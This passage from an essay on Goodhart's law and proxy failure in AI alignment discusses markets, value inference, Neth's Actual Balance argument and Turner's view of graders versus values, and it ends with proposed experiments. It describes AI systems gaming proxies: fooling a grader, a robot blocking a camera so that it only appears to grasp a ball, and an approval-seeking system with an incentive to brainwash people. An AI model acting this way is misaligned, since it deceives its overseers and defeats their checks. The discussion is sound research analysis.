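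Warranties and reputation can fix much of this, but competition may make quality harder to see. *The natural state is goodhart* gives the example of airlines, which compete on the advertised fare and so move as much of the price as they can into extra charges. The flights that look cheapest can end up costing more and being worse.

A market can also produce excellent nails while poisoning a river. Suppose one factory sells a box of nails for £1 and dumps acid that does 50p of damage to a fishery, while a cleaner factory charges £1.20. Buyers choose the first and save 20p, but people who took no part in the sale lose 50p. The need to keep a reputation for good nails won't stop the first factory from polluting, because the pollution doesn't make its nails worse.

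It can also be unclear whose values a market reflects. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth recalls trying to find the utility function that a financial market maximises. He came across a result that even an ideal market, from which nobody can extract free money, need not have one. For example, if one family in a town wants bread and another wants roses, what the market supplies depends on which family has more money, and trade can change that.

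Markets are therefore good evidence that a pointer can serve a goal nobody has defined, at least when buyers can judge the result quickly and it mostly affects them. Much of what people might ask of an advanced AI system, such as managing a pension or redesigning a power grid, is hard to judge quickly, as the quality of a used car is. Wentworth himself notes that people got markets badly wrong many times, because it is hard to tell in advance which parts of a system are essential.

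### Whether values have a clean formulation

Steiner doubts that either human values or a pointer to them will be tidy. Inferring values from a physical system such as a person requires choosing a model of that system. Suppose Anna says she wants to stop smoking but buys cigarettes every day. One model treats the purchases as her real preference, and another treats them as the effect of an addiction. Both may predict her behaviour equally well. Economists disagree about such cases. John and colleagues cite Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued that an addict's behaviour reflects the addict's preferences by definition.

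If no fact about Anna decides between the models, there is no fixed G in M = G + discrepancy. The claim that every proxy for her values fails would then be neither true nor false until someone chose a model. Steiner proposes comparing different inferred values with one another instead of searching for one set of true values. The inferred values mostly agree in ordinary situations but disagree in very strange ones, so an AI system should avoid pushing the world into such situations. It should also learn how people want to be modelled. Anna, for example, might want it to give more weight to what she says than to what she buys.

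Wentworth answered a similar objection by arguing that things look messy until someone finds the right formulation. Competitive markets probably looked messy to most people before the middle of the twentieth century. As a student he thought biology was inherently messy, and he later decided he had been completely wrong. He accepts that if many capable people with strong incentives looked for a clean formulation and failed, their failure would be evidence of real messiness. Moral philosophers may have already supplied some of that evidence, although few were looking for a formula that could withstand optimisation. Another participant worried that Wentworth's view was hard to refute, since one can always blame apparent messiness on a poor model.

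A different objection is that even a complete science of how people come to want things wouldn't settle what an AI system should do. People's preferences conflict, and some concern things that don't exist, such as ghosts. A system that follows a person's current preferences inherits these contradictions, while one that aims for the person's later approval has an incentive to brainwash them. One proposal is to compare the person's approval of each plan before and after it is carried out, and choose the plan whose lower approval is highest. Its proposer recognised that a series of reasonable-looking steps could still turn the person into someone who approves of things they would now reject.

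One critic of Steiner's approach argued that the absence of true values makes matters worse, because Goodhart's law is already a problem when there is a definite target. Steiner answers that an AI system only has to land somewhere within a range of values that people could reasonably be said to have, which is easier than hitting a single point. It is unclear how much easier. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* repeats AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving's distinction between two possible worlds, "Adversaria" and "Basinland", and uses the second name for a world with a forgiving target. It adds that nobody really knows how hard the problem is.

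AI systems may not be able to avoid strange situations either, especially if people want them to invent new technologies. Steiner agrees that nobody has yet produced a working method, but his view still allows a useful partial standard. If every reasonable model of what a town's people value ranks a poisoned river below a clean one, an AI system can avoid poisoning the river without knowing which model is right.

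### Two general arguments for failure

John and colleagues call proxy failure an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal, including brains, governments, and animals choosing mates. Such a system usually can't observe its goal directly or foresee every consequence, but it still has to rank its options, so it relies on a proxy. Rewarding the proxy then creates pressure away from the goal whenever there are ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. They think a perfect proxy for a complex goal would often require perfect prediction of the future.

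They distinguish pressure on a proxy from its failure. Some biological signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they advertise. School grades can inflate and still show which pupils are better. A firm with a badly designed bonus may also have to change it or lose out to competitors. They say that nobody has yet rigorously tested their hypothesis that proxies are more likely to fail in more complex systems. Proxy failure can be an inherent risk even if some proxies are near-perfect, just as fire is an inherent risk of wooden houses even though most don't burn down.

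The journal published 20 commentaries alongside the article. Nonacs argued that a peahen who chooses a beautiful mate isn't being misled, because her beautiful sons will attract mates in turn. Pernu pointed out that an addiction is a success for the brain's dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that failure always depends on which goal one assigns to which part of a system, and that no single assignment is correct. This seems right, but it means we can't use their account to decide which goal an AI system ought to serve.

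Another commentary argued that the people of Hanoi understood what the officials wanted. People can usually work out the intention behind an imperfect instruction, even when they choose to ignore it, but most machines aren't built to do so. On this view, the remedy is a system that works out what people meant and aims to do it.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a mathematical argument about proxies that omit something valuable. Suppose the value of a world is its happiness plus its beauty, and the two compete for resources, as the number and strength of nails did. If the proxy counts only happiness, maximising it reduces beauty to zero.

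| Happiness and beauty at the start | Total at the start | Total after maximising happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

The best possible total is 6.64, so the proxy falls well short in both rows, but it does harm only in the first. Neth calls the condition for harm Actual Balance. It holds if the proxy omits something that is above its minimum today, and every achievable world where that thing is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's earlier condition required no limit to how bad things can get. Neth's condition doesn't require this, and it needs only a ranking of outcomes.

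Actual Balance seems plausible for human values. Any list of what matters will probably leave something out, and most people would rather keep the present world than lose friendship or privacy completely. But the result concerns the long run, and it assumes that everything valuable competes for the same resources. It also doesn't rule out a near-perfect proxy, because it applies only to proxies that omit something important.

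Neth concludes that a utility function covering everything people care about is too complicated to write down, and that a simple one will eventually fail. He thinks the best response may be to optimise a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and revise it. This works only if people notice the harm in time and the AI system lets them switch it off.

### An AI that shares the goal

These arguments are mostly about an optimiser that will exploit any flaw in its proxy. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), argues that much of the difficulty comes from assuming such an optimiser. He thinks a grader that scores every possible plan correctly is extremely hard to build, and also unnecessary.

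In one of Turner's examples, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care only about her opinion of his work, he has a reason to try anything that will impress her, including forging reports, and she has to catch every trick he can think of. If she makes him care about working hard, he has no reason to deceive her.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose goal is to make diamonds and which estimates how many each plan will produce. One plan is to consult a program persuasive enough to convince the system that it already has billions of diamonds. A system aiming only for high estimates would choose this plan, but one aiming for diamonds would reject it because it would foresee ending up with a false belief and few diamonds.

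The second system can still err by picking a plan it has overestimated, because it chooses whichever of several plans looks best. This is the regressional mechanism. But it isn't searching for the largest possible error, so the adversarial mechanism largely disappears. Turner also argues that values needn't be perfect. Someone who loves sweets would still love them if the word "sweets" no longer made their mouth water.

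Critics replied that the conflict remains but is harder to see. Suppose a programmer wants gemstones, but the system's concept of a diamond includes microscopic diamond dust. The system covers a desert in dust, which is a good outcome according to its own values. The programmer sees a loophole, just as she would if the system had fooled a grader. Another critic noted that a perfect grader and perfectly instilled values are both unrealistic, so the useful comparison is between imperfect versions of each.

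The system also has to acquire its values. Turner suggests rewarding the diamond-maker during training when it collects diamonds. Those rewards are a proxy, and training reinforces whatever earns them, whether or not it serves the designer's goal. Steiner mentions an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball by judging its behaviour. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked right to them. It didn't need to want to deceive anyone, because training reinforced the behaviour they had mistakenly approved.

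Turner's proposal therefore still seems to need a good proxy, but only during training, and that proxy may not have to cover as much. The rewards only have to be right about behaviour that occurs in training, which people can inspect, and not about every plan that a more capable system might later devise. This would be a large gain if the values a system learns in training carry over to new situations. If they don't, the system will competently pursue the wrong thing, and there may no longer be a grader to reject its plans.

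### Evidence that would change minds

Another unbreakable cipher would add little support for Wentworth's view, because few people now doubt that some formal goals have exact proxies. A formula for whether an explanation is misleading, for example, would be much stronger evidence. To test one, researchers could settle on the formula first, let a strong AI system search for explanations that it rates as not misleading, and ask readers who later learned the facts whether they had been misled. If several well-funded attempts to find such formulas failed, that would count against Wentworth by his own standard.

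John and colleagues allow for exceptions, so a single durable measure wouldn't refute them. A systematic sample would be stronger evidence against their view if it showed that targets in complex systems had failed no more often than the rest. To build one, someone could list the targets in a set of old government budgets without knowing how they turned out, then rate the complexity of each system. Neth's argument would seem less relevant to practice if people had often maximised a measure without losing the valuable things it left out.

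For Steiner, the important question is whether different ways of inferring values agree. Researchers could apply several methods to the same people and compare the predictions for unfamiliar choices. Close agreement would suggest that there is a definite target after all. Wide disagreement about ordinary choices would be a problem for Steiner too, because the models might then all agree on too few values to guide an AI system.

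Turner's claim may be the easiest to test. Suppose researchers train a system to write reports, using a grader that gives full marks to any report containing a particular nonsense phrase. They check that the phrase never comes up in training, then tell the system about the flaw and see whether it uses the phrase or writes a good report. If systems kept writing good reports as they became more capable, that would support the claim, as long as they didn't suspect a test. In a second version, the phrase would come up occasionally during training. If even a few rewards for using it taught the system to aim for high marks instead of good reports, the training proxy would have to be nearly perfect after all.
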